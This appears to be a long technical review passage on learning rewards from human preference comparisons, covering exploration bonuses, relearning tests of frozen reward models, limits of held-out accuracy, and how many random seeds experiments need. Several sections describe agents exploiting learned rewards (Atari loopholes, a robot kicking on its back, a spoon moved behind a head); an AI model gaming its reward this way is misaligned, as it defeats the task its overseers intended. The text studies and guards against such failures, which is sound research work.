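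Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there, apparently because the learned reward was high near the key. The risk is greatest when the agent can rarely reach the goal but can repeat a promising step indefinitely. A half-cheetah that runs continuously is less exposed because the action it repeats is itself the goal.

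### Uncertainty that more data can't remove

Randomness also affects exploration bonuses. An agent may fail to predict what happens next because it has seen too few examples (*reducible* uncertainty) or because the result is random (*irreducible* uncertainty). Only reducible uncertainty is a reason to collect more examples.

A curiosity bonus based on prediction error doesn't distinguish between outcomes that are random and outcomes the agent hasn't yet learned to predict. Suppose a button makes a dial jump to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best single prediction is 0, and its squared error is 1 every time, so the agent earns the same bonus on its millionth press as on its first. But the models in an ensemble trained on the same presses all come to predict roughly 0, and the variance between their predictions shrinks to about 0.01 after 100 presses and 0.0001 after 10,000.

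*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) tested this idea with ensembles of five models that predict the next observation. In one test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction-error bonus stayed higher for the 1s after training converged, but ensemble disagreement fell to almost zero for both.

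They also put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up random images. Without the television, the two bonuses guided the agent to the goal about equally well, but disagreement did better when the television was there. Disagreement also did better in Atari games in which the software randomly repeated the previous action half the time.

The fading isn't guaranteed in practice, because neural networks can go on disagreeing about something that is predictable but hard to learn.

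Labels also contain irreducible uncertainty, because the person may be indifferent between two clips. The entropy of the predicted label stays high for such pairs no matter how many labels the person gives, but disagreement between reward models should fall.

### Changing the environment on purpose

An operator with a simulator can choose which situations the agent meets instead of leaving them to chance. If a delivery robot's shortest route is entirely paved, comparing sensible routes won't show how much the person dislikes crossing grass. If the operator turns part of that route into grass, the person has to choose between a shorter route that crosses grass and a longer one that avoids it.

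Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, automate this. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. To produce one query, it works as follows:

1. Propose an environment, such as a set of road surfaces or an arrangement of objects on a table.
2. Draw many possible weight vectors from the current distribution and keep a few that differ strongly.
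3. Compute the best trajectory in that environment for each of them.
4. Find the pair of trajectories whose label would reduce uncertainty about the weights most.
5. Repeat with other environments, using a search method that learns which ones look promising, and show the person the best pair found.

Each clip in the query shows what the robot should do if one guess about the person's reward were true, so the differences between clips are lasting and directly relevant to the choice between rewards.

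Tung and colleagues simulated ten users with different weights in each of three tasks and measured the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. The correlation reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft (where the method controlled the wind), 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 for the delivery robot. It passed 0.95 within 4 queries in the spacecraft task and within 10 in the coffee task. A baseline modelled on the 2017 method, which mostly followed the best policy for the average weights in a fixed environment, levelled off at around 0.6.

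Removing either the designed environments or the trajectories from competing guesses made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was also worse in every case except the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. Those trajectories didn't have to reach the destination, which made them more varied but harder for people to judge.

A study with 25 people supports the same conclusion. After six queries per task, the median correlation on the table task was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 with the baseline. For deliveries, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. CRED's advantage over random trajectories on the table task wasn't statistically significant. People also rated CRED's queries easier to answer, giving them 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the random trajectories and 5 for the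 baseline.

The participants had instructions about what to prefer, and the features were few and chosen by hand. A neural reward model has no short list of weights to track, and finding the best trajectory for every guess in every candidate environment would take a lot of computation. The underlying idea is still easy to use. An operator who suspects that the reward model fails to distinguish speed from posture can build a slope or an obstacle that makes the two conflict.

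### Setting up useful comparisons

Randomising the starting state is usually the easiest change. The small perturbations in the standard half-cheetah won't turn it over, so the range of starting states has to be wide enough to include situations that call for different behaviour. It should also exclude states where the robot's actions make no difference.

Lasting variety in behavior requires policies that differ for a whole episode. These can be old checkpoints, policies trained from scratch, or a separate policy for each member of the reward ensemble. The software should pick one policy at the start of an episode and keep it to the end, because switching at every step reduces the differences between policies to noise. When the environment is random, giving both policies the same starting state and the same gusts of wind prevents either from looking better because its conditions were easier.

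The reward model should receive whatever the person's judgement depends on. A model that takes the current state and action usually receives the result of the action one step later, as part of the next state. It doesn't receive the result if the episode ends at that moment, the clip stops too early, or the observation leaves out something visible in the video. Adding the next state to the input and recording a few steps past the end of an event fix most of these cases.

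If the outcome can't be an input, the person can compare groups of runs. In the example with the jackpot of 100, a single risky run beats a safe one 34% of the time. Ten risky runs together beat ten safe ones about 65% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one hits the jackpot, and thirty beat thirty 96% of the time. Watching thirty clips for one label takes a lot of time, so comparing groups makes sense mainly for behaviour that is usually fine and occasionally disastrous.

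## Testing whether the true reward was recovered

A half-cheetah that gallops well at the end of training doesn't prove that its reward model is good. The model may be right only about the states a galloping robot visits, and may have got worse elsewhere without anyone noticing. The robot trained on a long series of reward models, and an early one may have correctly rewarded standing up. If the final one gets this wrong, the robot still gallops because it is already on its feet.

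*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler*, because its behaviour supplies the clips. A *relearner* is a fresh agent that trains afterwards on the finished reward model, so it has to learn everything from that one model, including how to stand up.

### The relearning test

In an experiment with a known true reward, the test has five steps:

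1. Train the sampler and the reward model together as usual, then freeze the reward model.
2. Create a new agent with random weights, an empty memory and a different seed.
3. Train it on the frozen model's predictions, with the sampler's algorithm and settings and no new labels.
4. Measure how much true reward it earns. Compare this with the sampler's score and with the score of an agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps.
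5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other seeds, because a single relearner can fail by bad luck on a good reward.

If nobody knows the true reward, a person can compare clips of the relearner with clips of the sampler, ideally without knowing which is which.

A relearner, meaning a new agent trained on the frozen reward model, can fail because the learned reward is wrong or because the agent never found the behaviour that the model scores highly. Scoring both the relearner and the original agent with the frozen model helps to tell these causes apart.

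| Relearner's true return | Relearner's predicted return | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the sampler's | Close to the sampler's | The reward model is good enough to train this kind of agent |
| Much lower | As high as the sampler's, or higher | The reward model overrates something the relearner does |
| Much lower | Much lower | The relearner never found the behaviour that the model favours |

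The reward model could still be at fault in the last row. If an agent trained on the true reward succeeds in the same number of steps, the learned reward is probably too flat over the behavior of an untrained agent. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove for language models that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to do. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger. Because the variance depends on the policy, a reward model can distinguish well between a skilled agent's gaits and still give almost no useful signal to an agent that is relearning from scratch and can only twitch.

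Passing the test is limited evidence that the true reward was recovered. A relearner that goes straight from twitching to galloping may never tip onto its back, so the test would not check the predicted reward for scooting. The result also applies to only one algorithm, one environment and one length of training.

### More training for the sampler, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues ran the test on a half-cheetah. Their method was close to PEBBLE without its early exploration, and it used a single reward network and randomly chosen pairs. A synthetic labeller that followed the Bradley-Terry model answered 2,000 queries about 50-step clips in 50 equal rounds.

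The experiment varied only how long the sampler trained between batches of labels, and the number of labels stayed the same. At the largest budget, 8 million steps in total, the sampler trained for about 160,000 steps between batches, compared with about 20,000 at a budget of 1 million. For each budget, McKinney and colleagues ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model, for a total of 50 relearners.

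With a larger budget, the sampler earned more true reward and the relearners earned less. Choosing the budget by the sampler's reward would therefore have selected the setting with the worst reward models. The results appear only as curves, so it is hard to tell exactly how much the relearners' reward dropped.

The proposed explanation is that too few clips showed poor behavior. In an example dataset from the 8-million-step budget, the clips were concentrated where the true reward is high, while a dataset from the 1-million-step budget covered the whole range. A sampler that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds can improve a great deal, so few clips show the stages between twitching and running. The reward model then learns to distinguish a fast gallop from a slightly faster one, but a relearner first needs a reward that distinguishes better twitches from worse ones.

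This remains a hypothesis, because McKinney and colleagues did not, for instance, add clips of poor running to the larger budget's data and check whether the relearners recovered. They also did not vary policy entropy, so the experiment bears on entropy collapse only indirectly. It suggests that narrow data can spoil a reward model, whatever made the data narrow. A collapsed policy gets stuck on bad behaviour, whereas the sampler here narrowed around good behaviour, so convergence can evidently harm the reward model even when it does not harm the agent.

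The budget effect did not appear in a much simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid with a reward in one corner. The sampler and the relearners both improved with more training and then levelled off, with the relearners slightly ahead. McKinney and colleagues also measured the *EPIC distance* between the learned and true rewards, which compares them over a chosen set of transitions after removing differences in scale and potential shaping. The distance began to grow after 400,000 steps but the relearners did no worse, so a learned reward can become less like the true one without reducing the performance of agents trained on it.

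They suspect the grid is too small for partial failures. The sampler either finds the best policy for each new reward model, in which case a relearner would do the same, or explores too little and fails completely. The evidence for the budget effect therefore comes from only one robot, which has a very simple true reward.

### High rewards in an empty room

McKinney and colleagues' other grid task shows how a relearner can fail when the sampler does well. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers soon settle there, so the clips show little of the outside room, and the network's predictions for it are mostly guesses.

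With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to no reward. With an ensemble of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The ensemble barely changed the samplers' performance, so judging runs by that measure, as is usual, would not have revealed the ensemble's main benefit.

Averaging helps here because the relearner looks for the highest predicted reward anywhere. Suppose the inside room gives 10 per step and a network's predictions for 200 outside cells scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 200 is typically about 11, so the best policy under this reward leaves the inside room for a worthless cell. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 and the highest outside prediction to typically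 about 5, so the relearner stays inside.

Real networks make correlated errors, so the reduction is usually smaller. The ensemble also doesn't learn the true reward of the outside room. It only makes a very high estimate of that reward less likely, which is enough when the sampler has already found the best room. If the outside room were better, averaging would not reveal it.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

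Ibarz and colleagues had run a similar test five years earlier. They took the reward model from the best run of each of their nine games, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though learning should be easier when the reward model is finished from the start.

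In these three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply, as in the middle row of the table above, because the agents had found loopholes in the learned reward. Mistimed rewards are one likely source of these loopholes. The learned rewards matched the true ones closely across 1,000 steps but less closely across 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early by repeating the moment just before the real event.

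In the 2017 runs where Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start, the reward model was trained only on an untrained policy's behaviour. This may explain why the Pong agents avoided losing points but didn't score. An untrained player loses points constantly and hardly ever wins one, so the reward model could learn from its clips that losing is bad, but little about scoring. The half-cheetah relearners seem to have had the opposite problem, since their reward models were trained on too little unskilled behaviour.

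Both teams concluded that people should keep labelling while the agent trains. Once an exploit takes up much of the agent's time, it appears in the clips, the person marks it down, and the reward model changes. Ibarz and colleagues saw this happen. During live training, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the drops were temporary. They found lasting exploitation only when the labels had stopped.

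That is a good answer for someone who wants one trained agent for one environment, since they can keep the sampler and delete the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, though they would call it learning a policy from preferences rather than learning a reward.

Live labelling is not enough if the reward will be reused, for example to train a larger network, try a better algorithm, move to a changed environment or continue training after the last label. It closes only the loopholes that this agent found while someone was labelling, and it misses rare ones. Ibarz and colleagues collected 6,300 labels on pairs of clips over 500 rounds after the initial batch, or about 25 clips per round. An exploit that takes up half the agent's time would show up at once, but one that takes up 1% would appear in a clip only about once every four rounds, and the person would still have to notice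 it.

### Held-out labels

Relearning takes a lot of compute because every test is a complete training run. The usual quicker check is to set aside some labels and count how often the reward model predicts them correctly. The 2017 system holds out about 37% of the labels for each network in the ensemble and uses them to adjust regularisation, so that the loss on them stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, but the held-out clips come from the same agent as the training clips.

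Suppose that the true reward is the half-cheetah's forward speed, and that the reward model has learned to reward fast leg movement instead.

| Clip | Forward speed (true reward) | Leg movement (predicted reward) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow gallop | 3 | 3 |
| Medium gallop | 4 | 4 |
| Fast gallop | 5 | 5 |
| On its back, kicking | 0 | 8 |

If the sampler produces only galloping, the reward model will rank 100% of the pairs correctly. But if a new agent trained on this model discovers kicking, it will choose kicking over any gallop and receive no true reward.

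A few clips of kicking in the held-out set would barely lower the model's accuracy. If 1% of clips show kicking, about 2% of pairs compare it with a gallop, so accuracy falls to 98%. With 700 labels, a 37% held-out share is 257 pairs, and the model would get about five of them wrong. Ibarz and colleagues found mistakes in 5% to 10% of their human labels, so five errors would probably not prompt an investigation. If half the clips showed kicking, however, the model would get only a third of the pairs with a clear winner right.

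Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same pattern in three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They produced trajectories by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories, and trained new agents on the resulting reward models. The table gives averages over three seeds.

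| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Predicted return of the two agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out a failure to optimise, because in every task the reward model scored the worse agent higher than the better one.

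In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approach the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth in almost every clip. The reward model learned the direction instead of the distance, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

These clips ranged from expert to very poor behaviour, so they had the spread of true reward that was missing from McKinney and colleagues' larger-budget data. This spread wasn't enough, because the data also has to distinguish features that matter from those that merely occur alongside them, and few clips, if any, showed a spoon behind someone's head. Tien and colleagues reduced the problem by removing inputs that don't affect the true reward. In the reaching task, removing joint angles and joint velocities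 drastically improved the trained agent, though held-out accuracy rose only slightly. In other experiments, reward models with over 99% accuracy sometimes still produced bad policies.

The loss on the labels is even harder to interpret than accuracy, which can be high even when the learned reward is useless. The loss on a tie is at least 0.69, so if 80% of the labels are ties, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.55. A high loss can also come with a useful reward. In Enduro, the loss was more than four times the minimum possible, apparently the worst fit of all nine games, yet the agent played better than the human expert. Points in Enduro depend on small differences in speed, which the reward model had missed, but it had learned that crashes are bad.

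### Clips from other policies

A better test set includes behaviour that the sampler doesn't show. The operator can collect clips from untrained policies, old checkpoints, runs with other seeds and episodes with unusual starting positions. Two hundred labelled pairs are enough to estimate an accuracy near 90% with a standard error of about two percentage points. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of pair helps, since an overall average can hide a case like the kicking robot.

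Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three general-purpose reward models for real robots this way. These models score a video of a robot against a written instruction. They are trained mostly on successful behaviour, or with artificial failures and general knowledge from other sources. Human evaluators also scored the test videos, which showed a variety of robot policies. Guessing would match the human ranking on 50% of pairs. The models matched it on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for tool use.

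The models mostly erred by giving rewards that were too high. In one video, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, and all three models gave the attempt a high reward. In another, two of the models kept raising the reward while nuts spilled off the plate. Adding videos of real failures to one model's prompt brought its rankings closer to people's. Tian and colleagues therefore want robotics groups to publish the failed runs they usually filter out.

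Accuracy on a broad test set still doesn't reliably predict how well the next agent will do. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured how much a simulated true reward improved. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

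One reason accuracy only weakly predicts the outcome of training is that some of a reward model's errors don't affect a given policy. Suppose the model ranks a fall above a stumble but scores both below the half-cheetah's average. Training moves the policy away from both, so the error is harmless. When Shang and colleagues stopped counting such errors, accuracy usually predicted the outcome better, but the correlation was still weak. The same error could harm a relearner. An untrained robot's average is so low that a fall may score above it, in which case training makes falls more likely.

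*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models. A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicted well how useful it was for picking the best of several finished responses. Accuracy was a less reliable guide for reinforcement learning, where results could get much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. Picking the best response only requires the reward model to rank what an existing policy produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the new responses expose errors in the reward model that the benchmark responses did not.

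*ResponseRank* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It trained reward models on 4,000 synthetic comparisons in three robot tasks and a driving task, with five runs per setting. Its method generally improved both the accuracy of the reward models and the performance of agents trained on them. This doesn't contradict the other findings, because *ResponseRank* compares two ways of fitting similar data, whereas Shang and colleagues compared 13 reward models with different origins. Accuracy is probably good enough for choosing between two training methods on the same clips, but not for deciding whether a reward is safe to optimise.

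### Predicted against true return

In experiments with a synthetic labeller, the researcher can plot the total predicted reward for each stretch of behaviour against the total true reward. If the model has recovered the true reward up to scale and offset, the points lie on a straight line. This check is more informative than accuracy because it also shows whether the gaps between good and bad behaviour are the right size.

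Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward, each summed over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human labels often couldn't tell over 25 steps whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, the errors mostly cancelled and the points came close to a line. Both lengths are worth plotting, since timing errors that an agent can exploit are hard to see over long stretches.

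If all the behaviour in the plot comes from the sampler, the plot, like held-out labels, can't reveal reward errors on behaviour the sampler doesn't produce. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on synthetic labels looked well aligned with the true reward in these plots, and training an agent on a frozen reward model from a successful run still led the agent to exploit that model.

The plot is much more useful when it follows a relearner over the course of training. If predicted and true return rise together, the learned reward remains a good guide as the agent gets better at earning it. If they diverge, the plot shows how long an agent can train on the learned reward before it becomes unreliable, and clips from just after that point show what went wrong. With human labels, a person can compare clips from successive checkpoints instead. Twenty comparisons per checkpoint should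 reveal a large drop like the one in Hero, but not a slight decline. Those clips are also excellent queries for another round of labelling, but the next test then needs a new relearner, because the old one's exploits are now part of the training data.

### Recent tests of reuse

Few recent papers on robot preferences include a relearning test. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill ran one in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), in response to McKinney and colleagues. Their method starts from a flawed, hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. They then trained new policies on the corrected reward in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose monitoring, with three seeds each.

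All three rewards produced near-optimal policies when the new agents trained for as long as the original ones. With more training, the pandemic policy improved further, but the glucose policy got worse. The glucose reward would therefore have passed a relearning test of the usual length. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new agents for no longer than the agents in the repair stage. But someone who expects to use the reward with a stronger algorithm should test it by training new agents for several times longer than planned, to find out when further training starts to make the policy worse.

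Their method may be robust partly because every query pairs the current policy with a fixed *reference policy*, so the comparisons never consist only of the current agent's best behaviour. When they replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one, results were largely unchanged, and they conclude that the reference policy's coverage matters more than its skill. For a half-cheetah, the equivalent would be to keep some clips of an untrained robot in the queries throughout training. This would take almost no effort to try, but their evidence comes from rewards that were partly right to begin with. In a small grid task, the method failed when it started from a random reward.

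Moving the reward to a changed environment is a harder test. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) learned a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, then added wind and trained a policy that landed well in it. That reward came from demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that rewards learned from comparisons transfer equally well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a reward model fitted to observed rewards instead of labels. In a tomato-watering game, an agent trained on the frozen model collected far more observed reward than it could have by actually watering the tomatoes, while its true performance fell.

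## Running enough seeds and reading the spread between them

Repeating any of these experiments with a new seed can reverse the result. With the same code, settings and number of labels, a half-cheetah may gallop with one seed and scoot with the next. A single run can show that a method is able to produce a gait, but many runs are needed to estimate how often it will.

### What a seed changes

In ordinary reinforcement learning, randomness comes from the agent and its environment. Learning from preferences adds randomness from the reward model, the choice of clips to compare, and the answers about which clip is better.

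| Source of chance | What differs between runs |
| --- | --- |
| Initial weights of the policy | The first movements, and so whether the robot tips over early |
| Initial weights of the reward models | Predictions for behaviour that no label covers |
| Environment | The starting pose and any random transitions |
| Exploration | The torques drawn from the policy at each step |
| Clip sampling | Which behaviours the person gets to compare |
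| Label noise | Which answers are mistakes |

Researchers can replay a synthetic labeller's mistakes by reusing the seed that generated them, but they can't do this with a person, who may answer the same query differently on another day.

Even with a synthetic labeller, fixing the seed may not reproduce a run exactly. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that graphics processors and machine-learning software add randomness that the seed doesn't control. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends seeding and recording every source of randomness that can be seeded, then running several seeds instead of trying to make runs exactly repeatable. Exact repeatability helps with debugging, but it doesn't show how the method performs with a different seed.

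### How small early differences grow

Suppose the first labels include 12 comparisons of a gallop with a scoot, and the gallop's total reward is higher by 0.5. A Bradley-Terry labeller then prefers the gallop 62% of the time. In about 12% of runs, the labeller prefers the scoot in most of the 12 comparisons. In another 16%, the comparisons split 6–6, and the reward model's initial weights determine which gait it scores higher. If half of these ties result in a higher score for the scoot, the first reward model scores the scoot higher in about 20% of runs.

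With a fixed dataset, more labels would correct this error. When the policy being trained generates the data, entropy collapse can make the error permanent, so a few early labels can determine which of two very different final policies a run reaches. With 48 early comparisons instead of 12, the first reward model would favour scooting in only about 4% of runs.

Results from different seeds often split into successes and failures. If four half-cheetah runs each earn a return of 5,000 and a fifth earns 500, the average is 4,100, which isn't representative of any of the runs.

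The same thing happens without a learned reward. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Tosch and colleagues, 2019) trained standard agents on the scores of five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game, and then had each trained agent play 100 games. Actor-critic agents averaged 2,425 points in Q\*bert, but that was one of their least common scores because the distribution had two peaks.

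The two peaks can have different causes. In Q\*bert, individual agents had both good and bad games. In Space Invaders, the peaks appeared when Clary and colleagues pooled agents trained with different seeds. Playing more games with one trained agent takes little computation, but it measures only the first kind of variation. Measuring the second requires more training runs.

### The 2017 runs and a reproduction

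Christiano and colleagues averaged three runs for each Atari curve and five for each robot curve. They found that training on a learned reward tended to be less stable and more variable than training on the true reward, though average performance was similar. This variability matters to someone who needs one working robot, because two methods with the same average can have very different chances of failing.

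Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human labels. More runs would have needed new labels, because a different seed produces different clips, and reusing the old labels would remove much of the variation that the repeat is supposed to measure. But the cost was not prohibitive. They estimated that an Atari run with roughly 5,000 labels cost about \$25 in computing and \$36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Ten runs would have cost about \$610 and taken 50 hours of labelling. On a robot task, 700 labels take less than an hour, so labelling ten runs would take little more than a working day.

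*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes rebuilding the 2017 system as a side project. Near the end, when everything seemed to work, Rahtz went back to the simplest task, which was moving a dot to the centre of a square. He reran a job that had succeeded before, and only one of the three copies succeeded.

Three copies are too few to tell how reliable the settings were, because one success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. But the two failures were enough to show that the original success was partly luck, which studying that first run alone could not have revealed.

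The project took eight months instead of the planned three and cost about \$850 in cloud computing. Training an agent to win at Pong took 10 hours on 16 processor cores, so three seeds used 480 core-hours. Testing each idea with three seeds cost about \$15, so it is understandable that people stop at one.

### Reading 0.8 ± 0.4

Most papers report an average and a standard deviation, which can hide how few runs failed. Liang and colleagues tested RUNE, the bonus for disagreement between reward models, on sweeping an object into a hole. Over five runs with 10,000 labels, their results table lists success rates of 0.8 ± 0.4 for PEBBLE and 1 ± 0 for RUNE.

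Four complete successes and one complete failure have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the 20-point gap in the table probably comes from a single run. If the two methods were equally reliable and one of the ten runs failed, the failed run would be one of PEBBLE's half the time.

An exact binomial interval gives the range of true success rates consistent with the observed number of successes. The 95% interval is 0.28 to 0.99 for four successes in five runs and 0.48 to 1 for five in five, so the two largely overlap. A method that fails 20% of the time still succeeds in all five runs with probability $0.8^5$, or 0.33.

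For unlocking a door, RUNE's result is also 0.8 ± 0.4 with both label budgets, while PEBBLE's are 0.66 ± 0.42 and 0.64 ± 0.45. Success rates with PEBBLE's averages can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.48, so most of its runs must have ended near 0 or near 1.

The table as a whole is better evidence than any one row. RUNE is ahead of PEBBLE in ten of the twelve comparisons and level in the other two, which would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. However, Liang and colleagues tuned the exploration bonuses, considering three decay rates for RUNE, and report the best results. If every setting had a true success rate of 80%, the best of three settings with five runs each would still succeed in all five runs 70% of the time. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds would remove the advantage gained by selecting the best result.

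### How the standards developed

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran trust region policy optimization ten times on the half-cheetah task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups ($p=0.0016$), although the method was the same in both. There are 126 ways to make this split and the published plot shows only one, so the experiment shows that such a difference can happen, but not how often.

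Henderson and colleagues also found differences that extra seeds can't average out. Three public implementations of this algorithm, run with the same settings, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the half-cheetah. Researchers should therefore compare a new method with a baseline that runs on the same code, after checking that the baseline matches its published results.

Agarwal and colleagues then measured how many runs a comparison needs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game, and drew smaller random sets of those runs to see how much the results varied. They found that comparing median scores across games takes closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 commonly believed to be enough. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes the walking and running tasks common in preference learning, most algorithms did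 not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat.

Few groups can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting methods that work with three to ten. One is a *bootstrap* interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the existing runs with replacement and recalculating the average each time. Resampling separately within each task and then combining all tasks gave reliable intervals with about ten or more runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

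The bootstrap can fail completely on a single task. RUNE's five runs were all perfect, so every resample is too, and the bootstrap interval is 1 to 1. The exact interval starts at 0.48, which makes it safer for success rates on one task.

They also recommend the interquartile mean, which gives a stable number with fewer runs because it averages only the middle half of the results. This makes it useful for comparing typical scores, but poor for measuring how often a method fails. If two of ten runs fail and eight succeed, the interquartile mean is still 100%.

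This matters in preference learning, where use of the interquartile mean is spreading. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use it with ten seeds because, they say, outlying runs are common in the field. They summarize the robot-arm tasks by comparing methods at the first step where any method has had eight of its ten seeds reach 100% success. That method's interquartile mean is then 100% by construction, whatever happened to its other two seeds. Any failures would show up in a simple count, or in the plots of score distributions that Agarwal and colleagues recommend alongside the interquartile mean.

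### How many seeds recent papers run

Five runs are still the norm in preference learning. Ni and colleagues used five for SENIOR. *Preference VLM* (2025), which combines human labels with labels from a vision-language model, also used five, as did *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), which learns from recorded behaviour. Cao and colleagues used 10, and UBP2's experiments used 10 to 15.

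In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) also averaged five runs when testing how algorithms cope with labellers who make systematic mistakes. On the sweeping task, the standard deviation often equalled or exceeded the average. If each run either succeeds or fails completely, this happens when at most half of them succeed. Five runs are too few to rank methods that vary this much, even if they are enough to show that a kind of label noise makes learning unreliable.

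The width of an error bar also depends on which statistic it shows. *Preference VLM* shades the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average. For five runs, the standard error is less than half the standard deviation. If PEBBLE's 0.8 ± 0.4 were reported with the standard error instead, it would become 0.8 ± 0.2, and the failed run would be harder to guess.

### Choosing the number of seeds

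The number of seeds should come from the smallest difference that would matter. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to calculate it with a power analysis. If the two methods' results have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and their true averages differ by $\Delta$, the number of seeds needed for each method is approximately

$$n=7.85\,\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{\Delta^2}$$

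This number of seeds gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. If both methods have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 16 seeds per method for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points.

All-or-nothing results are much more demanding, because a success rate of $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$. The formula then gives these numbers:

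| True success rates of the two methods | Seeds per method |
| --- | --- |
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 80% and 100% | 32 |
| 60% and 80% | 79 |
| 80% and 90% | 197 |

An exact test needs somewhat more runs. Colas and colleagues warn that the usual tests have different error rates than expected when the data violate their assumptions, and a mix of ones and zeros is far from the normal distribution that a t-test assumes. With five runs per method, the result of an exact test is significant only if the numbers of successes differ by at least four.

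Showing that one method is reliable takes fewer runs than ranking two methods. Fourteen successful runs in a row rule out a failure rate of 20% or more at the 5% level, and 29 in a row rule out a rate of 10% or more.

The standard deviation is unknown at first, so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. It also suggests running both methods with the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed if seeds that are hard for one method are also hard for the other, which is likely when both start from the same trained checkpoint. In the preference loop, the two methods soon produce different clips, so their results may have little correlation even with a shared seed. The pilot will show whether the paired results are correlated.

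A comparison could then run as follows:

1. Before the first run, define success and the step at which to measure it. Agarwal and colleagues found that taking the best score during training, instead of the score at the end, can change results by more than the difference between methods.
2. Run the pilot and calculate the number of seeds. Ten runs determine the standard deviation only to within a factor of about 1.8, so it makes sense to round up generously.
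3. Run every planned seed and keep every result. If a power cut ends a run, repeat it with the same seed. If the policy breaks down, count it as a failure.
4. Plot each run as its own line, and give the number of successes with an exact interval. When there are several tasks, add a bootstrap interval for the average across them.
5. Publish the individual results so that others can reanalyse them.

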